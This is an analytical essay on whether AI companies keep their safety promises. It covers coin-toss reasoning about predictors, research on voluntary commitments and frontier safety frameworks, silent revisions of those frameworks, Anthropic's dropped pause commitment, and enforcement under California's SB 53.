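Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the eight ventures and treats the results as a predictor. If every outcome is either good or bad, the tosses will match all eight with probability (½)⁸, or 1 in 256. A perfect mismatch would look just as impressive, because the factor could then be said to prevent success, so the chance of a perfect fit in either direction is 1 in 128. Someone who tries ten such coin-toss predictors has a chance of 1 − (127/128)¹⁰, or about 8%, of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

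That assumes eight known outcomes, but only the Institute, Novamente and DeepMind have a reasonably clear verdict other than "untested". With three outcomes, a coin-toss predictor has a 1 in 4 chance of a perfect match in one direction or the other, and ten such predictors will produce at least one perfect match about 94% of the time.

Real predictors are weaker evidence than coin flips in one way, because people choose them after they know the results. The Institute is the only one of the eight that relied on donations, and probably the only one with two founders who shared a surname. Both facts "predict" its success perfectly, and we have only common sense as a reason to take the first more seriously.

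The ventures also shared founders and staff, so their outcomes are not independent of each other.

Judging promises only by those that were tested also introduces a bias, because the companies that reach the point where a promise applies are not a random sample. Suppose that 100 companies promise to pause at a certain level of capability, and half of them really would. If 10% of the sincere companies reach that level, and 20% of the others do because they spend less time on safety, five companies will pause and ten will not. An observer would conclude that a third of such promises are sincere, when half are.

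Lost records probably create the opposite bias, making the success rate look higher than it was. A company that keeps a promise has good reason to publicise it, while one that drops a promise may delete the page. In a hypothetical case where companies kept ten promises and dropped ten, but evidence survives for nine of those kept and five of those dropped, the apparent success rate would be 64% instead of 50%. Nobody knows how large either bias is for the real ventures, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

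### Formal policies, founders and credible promises

Research on other organisations offers some help, since people have studied broken and empty policies for much longer than they have studied AGI startups. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy and resources, and improve an organisation's chances of survival, whether or not they help with the work. According to its abstract, organisations that follow these expectations reduce their internal coordination and control to preserve their legitimacy. They "decouple" the formal structure from what people do every day.

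This would explain some of the startups' silence. In 2002 few investors, customers or regulators expected a small software firm to have a policy on AGI safety, so Adaptive AI had little to gain by adopting one. By 2014 a company in DeepMind's position could gain a good deal from an ethics board. Google set one up but said almost nothing about its work, which is consistent with decoupling but also with a confidential board that worked well.

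The theory fits the Singularity Institute poorly. Its donors were paying for caution, so the staff could hardly treat the policy of caution as a formality and ignore it in their work.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations tend to keep traits from the time of their founding, which later researchers called imprinting. Goertzel's approach fits this pattern, since he kept the idea of raising a young AI among people and rewarding it for their happiness through one bankruptcy and under several funders. The Institute is the worst example of imprinting, although it is the only venture that clearly kept a safety promise. It began with a plan to build superhuman AI as fast as possible and now campaigns to stop others from building it.

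Economists call a commitment credible if its author will still want to keep it, or be unable to break it, when the time comes. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Suppose that breaking a promise would earn a company £100 million, but discovery would cost it £400 million in lost trust and business. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected loss is £80 million, so the company has a reason to break the promise. At 30%, the expected loss rises to £120 million, and the company has a reason to keep it.

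This calculation connects several of the six explanations. The £100 million is the cost of keeping the promise, critics raise the chance of discovery, and a court or regulator can add to the penalty. Precise wording helps only by making discovery more likely, which may be why it achieved so little on its own.

### What companies did after promising things to governments

Later AI companies have made many more promises than the startups did, often to governments, and researchers have begun to check them systematically. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately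 scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with the whole team.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later.

The results fit the cost explanation fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only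 the lower figure fits their other results, because the remaining five companies scored no more than two thirds each, so the average for all 16 could be at most about 21%.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that produce either, so they met most of this commitment without having to act. Their promise was untested, like a safety promise from a company that sells phone agents.

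A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may have kept it without publishing anything, since most of the commitments did not require publication and some secrecy about security is sensible. The scores therefore favour companies that publish a lot. Wang and colleagues also mention that MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories, in 2024, what they had done. All except Inflection replied. Their answers showed action on watermarking and on testing models for dangerous behaviour, but less on sharing information. Neither exercise shows how much the companies would have done without the commitments.

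The companies that signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further by promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This is close to what the Singularity Institute had promised 20 years earlier, except that many of the signatories were already building powerful models.

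The 20 signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three from China, had not done so. The promise was easy to keep and precise enough for anyone to check, but that wasn't enough to make every company keep it. Some of the eight may have believed that their models were too weak to need a framework, but they had still promised to publish one.

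### How companies rewrote their own rules

Twelve companies did publish frameworks, which typically describe the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

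The criteria build on earlier work by some of the same people and are demanding for a young industry, so the companies' wording matters more than their scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like a pause, and left the final decision to their executives. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The companies wrote these vague terms themselves, whereas Hibbard had complained in 2003 that a rich organisation could define the Singularity Institute's vague terms to suit itself.

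Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions from two companies. In 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Its next version said only "historical rates" and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

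That last detail comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), which measured how openly companies make such changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

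The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, a reader would not have learned both things from the account. For 30%, the account did not mention even the general kind of commitment that had changed. The other four revisions, all by xAI, had no account. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. They left 70% of weakenings unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

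The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each counts as a gain, losses make up just under half of all the changes, which looks less like a steady retreat. A simple count is not enough to establish whether there was a retreat, because it gives a promise to publish a report the same weight as a promise to stop training a model.

Zhu's method also has a weakness. Zhu wrote the coding rules and was the only person who judged the changes. Language models from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks. Their coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the 30% figure. On a small sample, though, coding by two other models gave 52% and 55% for the higher figure, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the broad result does not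 depend much on who did the coding.

Zhu thinks the difference in how companies report good and bad news fits Meyer and Rowan's theory. A company that merely lost track of details would presumably forget improvements as often as retreats, while one that keeps up a formal structure for outsiders would talk more about what it adds. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding things, since the people who write these summaries may just be proud of the new features.

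Both studies deal with what companies wrote. It is harder to find out whether their staff follow the frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance are still limited, partly because there are no standard external audits.

### Anthropic's cheap promise and its expensive one

Anthropic allows a closer comparison than any of the startups because it kept one part of a policy and dropped another. The company's leaders were the same for both parts and its critics were much the same, so neither group can easily explain why only one part survived.

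In September 2023 Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards once models reached certain levels of ability, and required Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them in time. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, including programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. That commitment counts as kept, and Anthropic (2026) judged the cost to the company reasonable.

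Anthropic was announcing version 3.0 of the policy at the time, which dropped the promise to pause. It explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yudkowsky had once used much the same argument for haste but had rejected it by 2008.

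The new policy was largely the work of Holden Karnofsky, who in 2011 had pressed Tallinn on how the Singularity Institute could hold itself to account. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise had always contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

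Many people had not understood the promise that way. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the change, one person recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The comments also included the objection that nobody has committed to a pause if they can change the commitment whenever they like. A reply, evidently from Karnofsky, said his writing on such policies had generally discussed escape clauses and aimed at regulation. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word.

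Both sides have a point, because the written policy allowed exceptions, but employees who compared it to Ulysses' mast gave people a reason to rely on it. The comparison is also inexact, since Ulysses' crew had orders not to untie him and Anthropic could release itself from its policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards and would now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They also faulted the old policy for giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Yudkowsky's 2001 rules had the same fault, because they let each company decide what stage its AI had reached.

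The promise to pause counts as revised because Anthropic explained the change at length before it reached the higher levels. But Zhu found 86 material changes in this revision and judged that the company's account did not mention 27 of them, even in general terms.

Other companies that had made demanding promises did much the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that even the leaders were retreating from earlier commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. All four had also gradually given up earlier bans on military uses.

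None of these companies held to its promise, though they answer to very different people: Anthropic consults an outside trust, a nonprofit controls OpenAI, Google owns DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. The competition they all faced therefore seems to have mattered more than who was in charge. But without a company that held to its promise under the same competition, these cases cannot show what doing so would have required.

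### Promises that somebody else can enforce

OpenAI has since made a few commitments that outsiders can enforce. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with California's attorney general in order to restructure. One condition gave its nonprofit a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a website hostile to the company, agrees that the appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum. The condition was precise, easy to meet and enforceable, so the case does not show which of these qualities led to compliance.

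A California law, SB 53, goes further by making a company's own framework binding. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI published one for this purpose in May and promised in it to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control over the AI.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is "confident" it has complied. OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. It had published assessments under the older framework, but the Midas Project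 says that framework does not cover loss of control.

The allegation has not led to any known ruling, but it shows how a precise promise helps critics. The Midas Project could compare the framework with the documents OpenAI released for each model and see that the tiers were missing. The penalty is a weaker part of the law. A company could probably lose more than $1 million by delaying a major model for a few days, so the fine alone would not affect its decision much, though a public finding that it had broken the law might.

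The law also lets each company decide what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that fears a fine can therefore follow its framework more carefully or rewrite it to promise less. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to list every commitment it has weakened. According to Zhu's figures, companies left 60% of material changes unclear or unmentioned in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five after.
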